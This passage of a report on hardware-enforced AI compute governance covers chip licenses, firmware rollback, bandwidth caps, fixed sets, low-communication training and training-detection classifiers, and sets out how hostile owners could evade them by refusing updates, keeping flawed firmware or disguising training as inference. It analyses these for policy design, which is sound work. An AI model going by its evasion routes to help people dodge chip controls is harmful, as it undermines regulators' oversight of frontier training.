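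Restarts make the shortage of fuses worse. In the 2024 design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license, so it must use a new license and burn another fuse when it restarts. Even with 18-day licenses, a chip that restarts once a week would use up 100 fuses in less than two years. It could not record another license after that, so the regulator would have to let it stop working or make its final license practically unlimited.

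Saving the unused allowance would avoid this waste, but it requires memory that the firmware can update and the owner cannot. O'Gara and colleagues consider flash memory a likely way to store the count, and suggest putting it in a secure enclosure to keep owners from changing it. Flash is too slow to update after every operation and wears out with frequent writing, so the chip might save the count once an hour. A small capacitor could supply enough power to save it again if the electricity failed. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before every hourly save, and most of that hour's use would go uncounted. The chip could counter this by rounding its recorded use up at each start. Existing chips that lack the protected memory could not save their allowance this way.

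### Copied, hoarded and forged licenses

An owner might try to run a thousand chips on one license. The device ID prevents this as long as the owner cannot change it. If a chip has secure memory but no ID, Petrie proposes that the chip generate a random ID and store it in that memory.

Owners could also hoard licenses, because the example license has no expiry date. An owner who expected a cutoff could request more licenses than its chips needed. Suppose a company runs its chips half the time but requests licenses as though they ran constantly. After a year, it would have saved enough to run them without interruption for another six months.

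Petrie's remedy is attestation, meaning that before issuing more licenses, the regulator could require a signed report from each chip showing that it had used its earlier ones. Another option is to put an expiry date in the license, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists as a possibility. The chip would then need a more reliable clock than the host computer's, which the owner can set to any date. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a real-time clock on the chip, which would need to resist attempts to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. It would also need a battery to keep time while the chip was off.

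Even honest owners need a few unused licenses in reserve, because otherwise a late delivery would stop their chips. These reserves limit how quickly a regulator can shut a chip down. If a chip holds three unused 18-day licenses, it can run for at least 54 days after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Regulators could allow smaller reserves for risky customers and larger ones for hospitals, but they would have to decide before they knew which customers would misuse their chips.

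The most damaging failure would be theft of the regulator's private key, because the thief could produce valid licenses for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, so that stealing one key would not be enough. Choosing the signers is both a political and a technical question. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, to limit how many a thief could unlock.

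Replacing a stolen private key would be slow in the firmware design because the matching public key is inside the firmware. Every affected chip would need an update, and whoever had bought forged licenses would refuse to install it. If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, nobody could issue licenses and all the chips would eventually stop, so the 2025 paper calls for backups in several places.

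### A fresh challenge at every start

For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a variant in which the chip requests permission each time it starts. The chip generates a request containing fresh random data, called a *challenge* or nonce, and the owner passes it to the regulator. The regulator signs the request and returns it, and the chip accepts the signed request only if it matches the challenge the chip has just issued. Because each challenge is new, an old license can't be reused, and the chip doesn't need to store a record of the licenses it has used.

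*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adopts this as its main method, with 128-bit challenges. A chip that used two licenses a day for five years would use 3,650, and the chance that its next challenge would repeat an old one is about 1 in 10³⁵. This assumes the challenges are truly random. An attacker who could make the random number generator repeat itself could reuse old licenses, so the paper suggests combining several sources of randomness to make that harder.

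The variant needs no fuses for counting licenses and stops owners from hoarding license files, but the regulator must be available whenever a chip restarts. After a power cut, a data center with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 new signatures before it could resume work. The 2025 paper recommends licenses that last for days, to give operators time to repair a broken connection. But the chips in its design start with an allowance of zero each time they power on, so a long license would not help a site that lost power and its network connection at the same time.

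Staff at an air-gapped site could still carry challenges out and licenses back in by hand, but they would have to do so after every restart, and the operator of a secret facility may not allow data to leave the building regularly. With stored licenses, someone can collect the device IDs once and afterwards only bring files in. But if the regulator demands attestation reports to prevent hoarding, those reports would also have to leave the building.

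### What the chip must already contain

Petrie lists five hardware features and rates two as highly important. The public evidence for the H100 comes from the Nvidia product brief he quotes and from Ansari, who mostly cites RAND.

| Feature | Purpose | Petrie's rating | Public evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Blocks altered or older firmware | High | The product brief lists both |
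| Nonvolatile memory that an attacker cannot easily modify | Stores the device ID and the record of used licenses | High, unless the chip requests a new license at every start | Rollback protection implies that some exists; the spare capacity is unknown |
| Attestation of the minimum firmware version and license use | Shows that old firmware is blocked and licenses are not piling up | Medium | The chip can produce attestation reports; license use would be a new field |
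| Several independent meters | Makes tampering with the count harder | Medium | It has several performance counters, built for debugging |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals or punishes physical attacks | Medium | Petrie cites none |

The main uncertainty is memory, since a chip could have secure storage for its minimum firmware version but no room for license records. Only Nvidia can say how many fuses are free on an H100. If there are too few, the chip could not use stored licenses and would have to request permission at every start.

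Petrie's medium rating for physical protection reflects his aim of getting something working quickly. He accepts that the system is open to physical attack without hardware changes, but hopes that such attacks would be too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. Protection against the hostile actor whom porby excludes depends on that hope being right, because the cryptography only forces an attacker to target the hardware, firmware or keys instead of forging a license.

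### Estimates and prototypes

Petrie estimates that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six months. In the best case, he thinks manufacturers could have the system on new chips within a year, and on chips already sold if their owners installed an update. A version with stronger hardware would follow in two to four years. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security.

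Petrie calls his figures rough because he had no access to the internal design of any AI chip. They estimate how long the work would take once a manufacturer committed to it, so a year without such a system doesn't refute them. But nobody has confirmed them by building one.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public prototype of a data-center GPU that requires this kind of renewable license. In April, Ansari placed hardware-enforced licensing in his "requires R&D" category, which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. He based his ratings on published literature, so they would miss any project a chipmaker has kept secret. By contrast, he expects building on chips' existing attestation features to require engineering but no fundamental research.

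A few working systems demonstrate related ideas. Intel On Demand showed that a commercial processor can check a signed permission before enabling a feature. The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* describes a proof of concept, built with the startup Mithril Security, for leasing a valuable AI model to a customer the owner does not trust. The system protects the model while it runs but does not license the chip.

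The closest analogue is probably the small device in *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), which places a gate between a processor and an accelerator that multiplies matrices. The device is built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A separate authority encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, accepts it only if the number is higher than any before, marks the approval as used, and then starts the accelerator. El-Hadedy tested the gate on a small computer with a language model as the workload. The gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated jobs. The check added about ten microseconds to each job.

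El-Hadedy's gate therefore shows that hardware can enforce single-use permissions with little overhead. Like Petrie's design, it records the use of a permission before the work begins. However, it has no meter, and it defends against malicious software on the processor but not against the machine's owner or physical attacks. The gate also holds a secret key, and anyone who extracted it could approve their own jobs. Petrie's chip stores only the regulator's public key. A reset erases the gate's memory of past approvals, so El-Hadedy has to assume that untrusted software cannot trigger one. The owner of an AI chip can cut its power at any time, which is why Petrie's stored-license design needs its scarce fuses.

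## Limiting speed, memory or networking instead of switching the chip off

When a chip's operating license expires, the chip stops all work, including work that nobody objects to. A regulator could instead leave the chip on and limit its speed, memory or networking. The aim is usually to obstruct *training* but not *inference*. In training, a developer builds a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) over many steps. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

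| Property | What sets it | What firmware could do after sale | Effect on training | Effect on inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Firmware, within what the silicon, power and cooling allow | Lower the maximum | Slows it almost in proportion | Slows the reading of long prompts more than the writing of answers |
| Number formats | The arithmetic circuits | Disable or slow a format, if the design allows it | Without 8-bit arithmetic, up to half the speed | The same, and models take up more memory |
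| Memory size | The memory stacks in the chip's package | Hide part of the memory | More chips for each copy of the model | The same, for large models |
| Memory bandwidth | The width of the memory connection and the memory's own clock | Lower the memory clock | Moderate slowdown | Slows the writing of answers almost in proportion |
| Interconnect bandwidth | The number and speed of the links, plus separate network equipment | Turn off some links | Severe for large runs that synchronize often | Small if the model fits in one server |
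| Which chips it may exchange data with | Cabling and network settings, which the owner controls | Check other chips' identities, probably with new encryption hardware | Limits the size of a fast cluster | Small if the model fits within the group |

Firmware can only restrict capabilities that the chip's hardware has. Manufacturers publish little about how much of the chip their firmware controls, so descriptions of how it could limit number formats and memory are informed guesses.

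### Clock speed, number formats and memory

Clock speed is the easiest property to change. GPU firmware already adjusts the clock to keep the chip within its power and temperature limits, and an update could lower the maximum speed. But the owner can make up for a slower clock with more chips or more time. A run that takes 10,000 chips 60 days at full speed would take them about 120 days at half speed. Chips also tend to use less electricity per operation at lower speeds, which would offset part of the owner's added cost.

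Removing a number format has a similar effect. A chip that lost its 8-bit arithmetic could do the same work with 16-bit numbers at half the peak rate. The H100's TPP wouldn't reflect the loss, because it is the same at both bit lengths.

Memory size matters more for training than for inference. In a common setup, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store the parameter, the latest proposed change to it and a running record of earlier changes. Training a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 GB, or at least 14 H100s with 80 GB each. Running the same model with 16-bit numbers takes 140 GB, which fits on two.

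Rules that define a large cluster only by its arithmetic speed leave out memory. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends that authorities also register any cluster with more high-bandwidth memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). He estimates that this would raise the cost of secretly training a model using 10²⁵ operations by about 50%.

Limiting memory bandwidth would slow inference more than training, so it is a poor choice if the goal is to spare inference. To write each *token* (a word or part of one), the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. If two H100s each hold half of the 70-billion-parameter model, each takes about 21 milliseconds to read its 70 GB at 3.35 TB/s, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. Halving the bandwidth would halve that maximum. Training would slow less because the chip does much more arithmetic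 with each number it reads.

### How much data the links must carry

Links between chips look like a better target, because large training runs depend on them. In the simplest arrangement, each chip has a copy of the model and processes different examples. At the end of each step, the chips average their proposed changes to the parameters, called *gradients*, so the copies stay identical.

For a 70-billion-parameter model, the gradients take up 140 GB as 16-bit numbers. In a standard method called *ring all-reduce*, the chips pass pieces of them around a ring twice, once to add them up and once to distribute the totals. With N chips, each chip sends:

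2 × (N − 1)/N × 140 GB ≈ 280 GB

A link that carries 400 GB/s in each direction takes 0.7 seconds for this transfer. At 25 GB/s, the speed of a 200-gigabit network port, it takes about 11 seconds. If the arithmetic for one step takes 5 seconds, the whole step takes 5.7 seconds with the fast link and more than 16 seconds with the slow one, and with the slow link the chips are idle for most of that time.

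In real runs, a group of chips shares each copy of the model, because 140 GB doesn't fit on one H100, and each chip synchronizes only its own part. Software can also start sending gradients before the step's arithmetic is finished. But chips that share a copy have to exchange intermediate results many times within a step, so they need fast links even more.

A limit on the links restricts training only as long as the chips have to synchronize often. If they synchronize once every 500 steps, each synchronization still takes 11 seconds over the slow link, but this adds an average of only about 0.02 seconds per step.

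### The A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia's export versions for China are the best evidence of how such limits work in practice. The US rule of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded both an arithmetic threshold and an interconnect threshold of 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with links that carry 400 GB/s instead of 600. It followed with the H800, a version of the H100 with links that carry 400 GB/s instead of 900. (Nvidia's figures add both directions together, so 400 GB/s means 200 each way.) Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly for AI, and left the arithmetic used for AI at full speed.

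Nvidia applied these limits at manufacture, so buyers never had an unrestricted version of the same chip to go back to. It is unclear from public documentation whether fuses, firmware or both enforce the limits. Unlike with the mining limiter, there appears to be no public report of anyone unlocking the links, though anyone who managed it in China would have had good reason to keep quiet.

The limits did not prevent large-scale training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with 671 billion parameters on 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster. Rahman gives the training compute as 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, around a third of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek's engineers restricted how many servers each token's data could go to, scheduled communication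 to overlap with arithmetic, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

That is 15 percent of the chip, but it doesn't measure the effect of the export limit. The limit applied to the links inside a server. DeepSeek's slowest connections were the network links between servers, and a buyer of H100s could have had the same ones. DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, so the effect of the slower internal links is unknown. The company did show that skilled engineers could work around them.

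The United States had already changed the rule in October 2023, dropping the interconnect threshold and relying on arithmetic performance, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, limits arithmetic instead of interconnect speed. It has the H100's full 900 GB/s links and larger, faster memory (96 GB at 4 TB/s), but performs only about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 15 percent of the H100's rate. Its TPP is about 2,370.

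An H20 is therefore a poor chip for training, but it can generate text at least as fast as an H100 when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. In April 2025 the US government began requiring an export license for it. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. That summer the government agreed to grant licenses. In under three years, the focus of US policy had moved from interconnect bandwidth to arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed within each rule's limits and partly because inference had become more important.

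### The fixed set

The A800 and H800 had slower links, but a buyer could still connect any number of them. RAND's 2024 report proposed limiting that number instead, using a design called a *fixed set*. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, where each chip can exchange data at high speed with the others but only very slowly with anything outside. The chips test for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an added chip, and disable themselves if they detect any.

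*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a pod of about 128 chips, which is plenty for running current models. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit rate, 128 H100s would need about two years to perform as many operations as were used to train DeepSeek-V3, and more than 60 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have to combine many pods to train a frontier model, and the pods' slow outside connections are meant to prevent this.

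A treaty could use this version without waiting for new chips. Inspectors could install special networking equipment and check the cabling through visits and cameras, without seeing the operator's code. That makes it one of the more practical options for countries that have agreed to inspections, but it can't limit chips whose location is unknown.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an *adjustable cap*. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and would check the identities of its partners before exchanging data. A regulator could raise or lower the number of partners each chip is allowed by signing a new limit. This is more flexible than a fixed pod, since one customer could be allowed 64 chips and another 10,000. But it also adds a vulnerability, because an attacker could raise the cap with a forged or stolen authorization.

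Where to put the check is unsolved. Cluster management software can monitor the whole network, but the owner runs that software. A network card or switch is harder to alter but can monitor only the devices directly connected to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves the chip, so that only chips with the right keys could read it. Whoever issued the keys would then control the size of the cluster. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its connection to the host computer, but it would probably need more of them for the faster links between GPUs.

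Hardware failures complicate any fixed group of chips. According to figures that Rahman cites, Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a pod of 128 would have one about every 16 days. Not every failure requires a new chip, but a pod that could never accept a replacement would slowly shrink. A procedure for accepting replacements, however, could also be used to add unauthorized chips.

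O'Gara and colleagues identify a more serious weakness. An attacker could combine two pods by compromising only a few devices and using them to carry averaged gradients from one pod to the other. An expiring license is better in this respect because the attacker has to defeat it on each chip. Data could also travel through the host computer instead of the restricted links, though more slowly.

### Training with little communication

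An attacker may not need a fast bridge. Since 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind have developed a training method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Instead of synchronizing after every step, several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for many steps. Then they compare results:

1. Each group subtracts its current parameters from the ones it had at the last synchronization. The difference summarizes everything it has learned since.
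2. The groups average these differences.
3. An additional optimizer applies the average to the shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds, and each group continues from the result.

If the groups synchronize every 500 steps, total traffic falls by a factor of 500. Each synchronization still sends its traffic in one large burst, so a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. The groups continue training while the data is in transit.

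The latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), lets each group run at its own speed and send its updates to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived. The researchers divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps. With eight groups, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Results also matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

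The same method makes it harder to stop a run by disabling some of its chips, because the other groups no longer wait for them. Douillard and colleagues simulated hardware failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips and found that it still did 88 percent of its potential useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional setup that could also drop failed chips. A chip that a regulator has switched off would affect the software in much the same way as a broken one. The method can also mix different generations of chips, so an owner could combine new, restricted chips with older, unrestricted ones.

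*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a 12-billion-parameter model was trained this way across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Those links are 40 to 100 times slower than the link of 25 gigabytes per second that made conventional training inefficient.

All these models are small by current standards. The largest published run that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a hundredth of the amount that once triggered US reporting rules. Their quality has also been in some doubt. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) observed that earlier research had mostly compared how well models predict text, rather than how they perform after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Douillard and colleagues have since reported that their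 method does not harm fine-tuning, at least at the sizes they tested.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a determined developer could do at larger scales. He concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, even over connections no faster than home internet. It would cost about three times as much as centralized training at 10²⁵ operations, and the ratio would rise for larger runs. The estimates for the largest runs are uncertain because he fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger. His general conclusion depends less on the exact figures, since a developer facing a ban might well accept a threefold cost.

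DiLoCo weakens the case for fixed sets. A pod of 128 chips with fast internal links is close to an ideal group for DiLoCo, since it can hold a complete copy of a large model and needs to communicate with other pods only occasionally. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect fixed sets to have modest benefits in the near term and call their long-term value "increasingly questionable". Rahman is more positive, writing that a fixed set would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on, but that is true only if the limit on outside traffic is far stricter than the one needed to stop conventional training.

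A bandwidth cap could be very strict and still allow a text service, because text takes up little bandwidth. A pod writing 300,000 tokens a second at four bytes each would send about 10 megabits per second. In Rahman's simulations, the cost of distributed training rises steeply as connections get that slow. But with a cap at that level, the operator would need more than a day to load a new 140 GB model, and the pod would be nearly useless for video. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that limits might have to be so strict that they permit text but exclude images and video. Regulators would also have to keep tightening the cap as researchers found ways to train with less communication.

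O'Gara and colleagues expect these advances to weaken licensing and location checks less, because both apply to each chip regardless of its location or connections.

### Telling training from inference

A chip could leave permitted work unrestricted if it detected forbidden training and slowed only that, as Nvidia's limiter did with cryptocurrency mining. Training and inference use the same matrix arithmetic but produce different patterns of activity. During training, the chips run steadily near full speed, exchange gradients at regular intervals and keep updating the parameters. During inference, the load rises and falls with the number of users, and the parameters stay the same.

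Ansari reports that classifiers have used signals such as power use, network traffic and memory bandwidth to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. These classifiers distinguished training from other computing in general, in cloud data centers where nobody was trying to fool them. Ansari also mentions that the chip itself could measure the share of its instructions that are multiply-and-add operations. This share helps distinguish AI from other work, but it would be high for both training and inference.

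Even a classifier with 95 percent accuracy would make too many mistakes to throttle chips automatically. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 jobs are forbidden training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs but would also flag about 50 permitted jobs, so five out of six alarms would be false. An inspector could investigate all 60 or so alarms, but slowing the chip at each one would mostly slow down honest users.

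Accuracy would also fall once owners had a reason to disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues note that owners could add irrelevant calculations or divide a run among several data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of making training 20 percent slower so that it resembles inference, a slowdown that a government or a large company could easily tolerate. Some training resembles inference even without disguise. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores, so the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they would for customers.

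Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, start from the assumption that neither the GPU's firmware nor its host computer can be trusted. Instead of reading the chip's own counters, a remote inspector sends it puzzles and times the answers. A GPU that is busy with something else will answer late. They designed four kinds of puzzle:

- a search for an input that gives a rare result, which occupies many of the chip's processors and much of its memory;
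- a chain of calculations that the chip has to do in order, so that extra processors don't shorten it;
- a large matrix multiplication, which occupies the circuits that do most AI work;
- a calculation on random data that the inspector has stored in the GPU's memory, which takes longer if the owner has moved the data elsewhere to free up space.

The search puzzle was tested on an Nvidia T4, a much smaller data-center GPU than the H100, both when it was idle and when it was running language models. A model that took up about 2 GB of memory delayed the answers moderately, and one that took up about 9 GB delayed them more. The chained calculations gave more consistent times than the search, whose length depends partly on luck.

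These delays show how busy a GPU is but not what it is doing. The language models in these tests were all performing inference, and a training run that used the same circuits as heavily could cause a similar delay. Monfared and colleagues present the measurements as rough indicators, not proof. Their method for recognizing hardware identifies the GPU model but not the individual chip, so an owner could keep one GPU free to answer the puzzles while an identical one did the forbidden work.

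The stored-data puzzle might be more useful as a restriction than as a classifier. If the inspector's data filled half of a GPU's memory and had to stay there, the owner would have only the other half for any job. The owner could still get around this limit with a spare GPU, so the inspector would need a way to check that each answer came from a different chip.

Classification becomes more reliable when inspectors can briefly see the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an inspector confirm that some chips are running inference on a particular model and record the chips' power use during that inference. Afterwards, the inspector would monitor only power use and investigate any departure from the recorded pattern. The operator would have to reveal sensitive code at the start and whenever it changed the model.

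## Updating chips that have already been sold

To add a license check or a networking limit to chips already running in data centers, a manufacturer has to change their firmware, and the owners have to install the update. Petrie proposes adding offline licensing this way. CNAS suggests a narrower use, for exports already planned to countries with a high risk of smuggling. The update would give those chips an early form of operating license, linked to the terms of the export license.

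### From release to effect

Suppose again that version 7 of the firmware has no restriction and version 8 adds one. Before version 8 can permanently restrict a chip, Nvidia has to sign it, a copy has to reach the owner, the owner has to install it, and the chip's rollback counter has to rise to 8 so that the chip no longer accepts version 7. The regulator then needs an attestation report to confirm that all this has happened.

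| Step | Cooperative owner | Indifferent owner | Hostile owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia signs version 8 | Plans a time to install it | Doesn't notice | Gets a copy and searches it for flaws |
| A copy reaches the owner | Downloads it, or carries it into an air-gapped site | Receives it if it comes with other updates | Keeps it away from the machines that matter |
| The owner installs it | Tries it on a few servers, then on the rest | Installs it if that takes no effort or brings some benefit | Stays on version 7 |
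| The counter rises to 8 | Raises it, perhaps after a trial period | Leaves it alone unless the installer raises it automatically | Keeps it at 7 |
| The chip attests | Sends a report for every chip | Sends reports if the software does so by default | Sends nothing, or reports only from a few chips updated for show |

Nvidia can take the first step without anyone's consent, but it may not want to. In 2021 it assured gamers that it would not limit cards they already owned, and buyers of data-center GPUs would presumably want the same assurance. Access to export markets is the obvious incentive, and CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department promise this access in advance to companies that add a specified set of security features. Petrie wants outside auditors and researchers to attack the design before its release, because a manufacturer has reasons to build it cheaply and disturb its customers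 as little as possible.

If Nvidia puts the restriction in the same release as ordinary security fixes, many owners who are indifferent to it will install it without much thought. But owners who dislike the restriction may then put off the security fixes too, which leaves their machines open to hackers.

Even a cooperative owner may be slow to install an update. Installing firmware usually means taking a server out of use and restarting it, so a company in the middle of a training run on thousands of GPUs will probably wait until the run ends.

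After installing version 8, the owner can return to version 7 until the counter rises. An honest owner may want to do so if version 8 crashes or slows the machine. Petrie proposes that owners raise the counter when they first install the new firmware, which would prevent them from going back if version 8 had an ordinary bug. If the counter were made of fuses, Nvidia could fix the problem only by rushing out version 9.

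The attestation report also has to include the counter's value. A report that gave only the current version would look the same whether or not the owner could reinstall version 7 the next day. Petrie doesn't know whether today's reports include this value, but expects that manufacturers could add it as a field.

### Refusing the update

A chip running version 7 can keep running it without anything from Nvidia. If the owner doesn't install version 8, the chip keeps its full speed and networking, and no signature or counter in the new release can affect it.

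An owner who wants to be sure of avoiding the update can cut the servers off from outside networks, so that no management software or careless employee installs it by accident. This has little effect on a training cluster, because its chips can still exchange data with one another and staff can carry training data in and the finished model out on drives. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 140 GB, which fits on a pocket drive. A company that answers customers' requests needs an outside connection, but it can put ordinary computers between its GPUs and the internet and block all traffic to and from Nvidia.

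Attestation doesn't solve this, because a regulator receives reports only from owners who choose to send them. Suppose the regulator has a register of 100,000 chips and gets valid reports from 93,000. The other 7,000 may include chips that are broken, in storage, in a laboratory that does classified work, or in a smuggler's data center. The regulator can send inspectors to the addresses it has, but the smuggler's chips will not be there.

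CNAS notes that governing chips this way would require some means of tracking who owns them, but a good register of chips already in use may not exist. A manufacturer might know the first buyer but not the company that later bought the server second-hand. An owner with 1,000 unregistered chips could update 100 of them, send 100 accurate reports and appear to comply fully.

The reports are more useful to owners who want to prove that they have followed the rules. O'Gara and colleagues describe location reports as a way for owners to give evidence that their chips have not gone to a forbidden buyer, which could spare them other paperwork. Owners who have updated their firmware could use firmware reports in the same way.

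### Old releases with flaws

An owner who has installed every update so far may also stop installing them. Suppose version 8 has a flaw that lets anyone skip the license check, and Nvidia fixes it in version 9. Petrie warns that an owner who never installs version 9 can keep using the flaw "indefinitely", because the chip's counter stays at 8.

Three otherwise identical chips could therefore end up in quite different positions:

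- One with its counter at 7 can run without any restriction, because its owner never accepted one.
- One with its counter at 8 has the restriction, but its owner can get around it by using the flaw.
- One with its counter at 9 has the repaired restriction and can't return to either earlier version.

Nvidia can't move a chip from the second position to the third without its owner's help. Fixing the flaw may even make it easier to find, since anyone can compare the two releases and see what changed. Rohlf expects a state could extract the firmware from its chips and study it directly, and writes that no amount of obfuscation would guarantee security. He also assumes states would try to steal the source code from the company and from the computers of the engineers who wrote it.

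New chips can have the same problem. Petrie proposes that the factory load the new firmware and raise the counter before sale, but the factory can block only versions that are already out of date when the chip leaves. A server that shipped with version 8 and spent a year in a reseller's warehouse would still run version 8, and a hostile buyer who had heard about the flaw in that version would look for such servers.

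CNAS proposes a security module on every high-performance AI chip that would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date, so that users would have "no choice but to update". However, the module on an isolated chip couldn't detect that new firmware had been released, so it would have to rely on something that expires. For example, the chip's next operating license could require the new firmware, and the owner would have to install it to keep using the chip. This works for most flaws, but not for one that lets the chip compute without a license or one in the module itself.

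It is therefore much cheaper to find a flaw before release than after. Petrie suggests a program that pays researchers to report flaws privately, perhaps funded by the manufacturer to give it a reason to get the design right the first time. He adds that DARPA, the US defense research agency, could run the program, as it ran a $20 million competition in AI and cybersecurity. CNAS proposes starting sooner, with a public prize for anyone who finds weaknesses in the hardware security of today's AI chips.

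### Reasons an owner might install it

**Legal compulsion** is Petrie's first choice where it is possible. A few orders could cover most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (companies that run enormous data centers) owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Companies of that size can't easily hide a refusal or move beyond the reach of the courts. But governments also have the least need for firmware controls on these companies' chips, because they could simply order the companies to restrict their own customers. A legal requirement has little effect on smugglers, who are already breaking the law, or on owners in countries that don't enforce it.

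**Warranties** are a milder inducement. Petrie suggests that owners might have to install updates to keep theirs. Suppose a chip costs $25,000, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the average price of an H100, and has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. The warranty is then worth about $1,250 a year, while renting the chip out full-time at $2 an hour would bring in about $17,500. An owner will therefore install an update to keep the warranty if they expect it to mean some extra paperwork, but not if they expect it to stop the chip. Warranties also run out after a few years, and the holder of a smuggled chip probably can't claim on one.

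**Access to future chips** matters much more to any company that is growing. Some export rules include a presumption of approval, which means the Commerce Department normally approves sales to certain buyers. Petrie suggests that owners with this status would lose it for future purchases unless they updated the chips they already had. At the latest published rate, the world's computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year. If a company has to keep pace with that growth, its current chips will provide only 38 percent of the computing power it needs a year from now. By refusing to update them, it could lose access to the other 62 percent.

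The threat is weaker against a buyer who expects to lose access to new chips anyway. A company that fears it will soon be blacklisted has a strong reason to keep its existing chips unrestricted, and one already on the blacklist has no future purchases to lose. A buyer could also put its old chips in one company and order new ones through another, so the threat works only if the regulator can tell that the same people own both companies.

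**New software** could require new firmware. Nvidia could, for instance, release a version of CUDA that runs only on chips with firmware version 8 or later. In 2021 it did something similar in reverse, when the firmware on its revised gaming cards required a recent driver. An owner who kept the old software would lose almost nothing at first, because it would still work as before. The disadvantage would grow over the years as developers stopped supporting the old software and tuning new models for it. A small company might update the firmware after two or three years. A state could pay engineers to maintain the old software, or to remove the firmware check from the new version, since that check would run on a computer the owner controls.

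These measures could considerably increase the number of updated chips, because owners who would not mind the restriction much will respond to any of them. They have little effect on an owner that already has the chips it needs and values having them unrestricted.

### Chips that ship needing renewal

If a chip needs a new license every few weeks, the regulator can require the latest firmware at each renewal. The chip stops working if its owner does nothing, whereas an unrestricted chip would keep working without the update.

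In an online discussion about locking GPUs, one participant proposed that Nvidia give away its GPUs and charge for their use. Each GPU would regularly send Nvidia a request to authorize another 10¹⁵ operations, and circuits scattered around the chip would block its signals when the allowance ran out. He thought AI companies might like this because they have less capital than Nvidia, and compared it to how airlines pay for the use of engines.

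One participant suggested running signed code on the chip instead of a fixed design, so that Nvidia could later add limits nobody had thought of in advance, such as on bandwidth or location. The other asked why he would let Nvidia send him restrictive updates when he could run his GPUs "in an underground bunker, using the old most broken firmware". The answer was that whoever signs the GPU's authorizations would refuse to sign until the owner had updated the firmware and sent proof.

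That answer is right for the chip they were discussing, which needed authorizations from the start, so the bunker's owner could compute only until his stored allowance ran out. It doesn't apply to an H100 in the same bunker today, because that chip has never needed authorization to run.

An update like Petrie's would turn an unrestricted chip into one that needs its license renewed. The owner has to cooperate only once, since refusing later would mean running out of licenses (unless the release has a flaw of the kind described above). Petrie would use the same license format for firmware-based and later hardware-based versions, so an owner with both kinds of chip could apply through a single process. An owner who understands how the update works will see that if they are going to refuse one, it should be the first. Even an owner willing to accept a license check today may not want to give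 a regulator the power to change the terms next year.

Owners' ability to refuse updates also complicates one of CNAS's arguments for acting early, that governments could require the security features now and leave them unused until they need them. If turning the restriction on takes an update, a hostile owner can refuse it. The feature would therefore have to be active from the day of sale, perhaps in a very lenient form. For example, each chip could ship with a one-year license that the regulator renewed automatically for everyone. Nobody would notice much difference, but the regulator could later shorten the licenses or attach conditions to them.

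### How quickly restricted chips would take over

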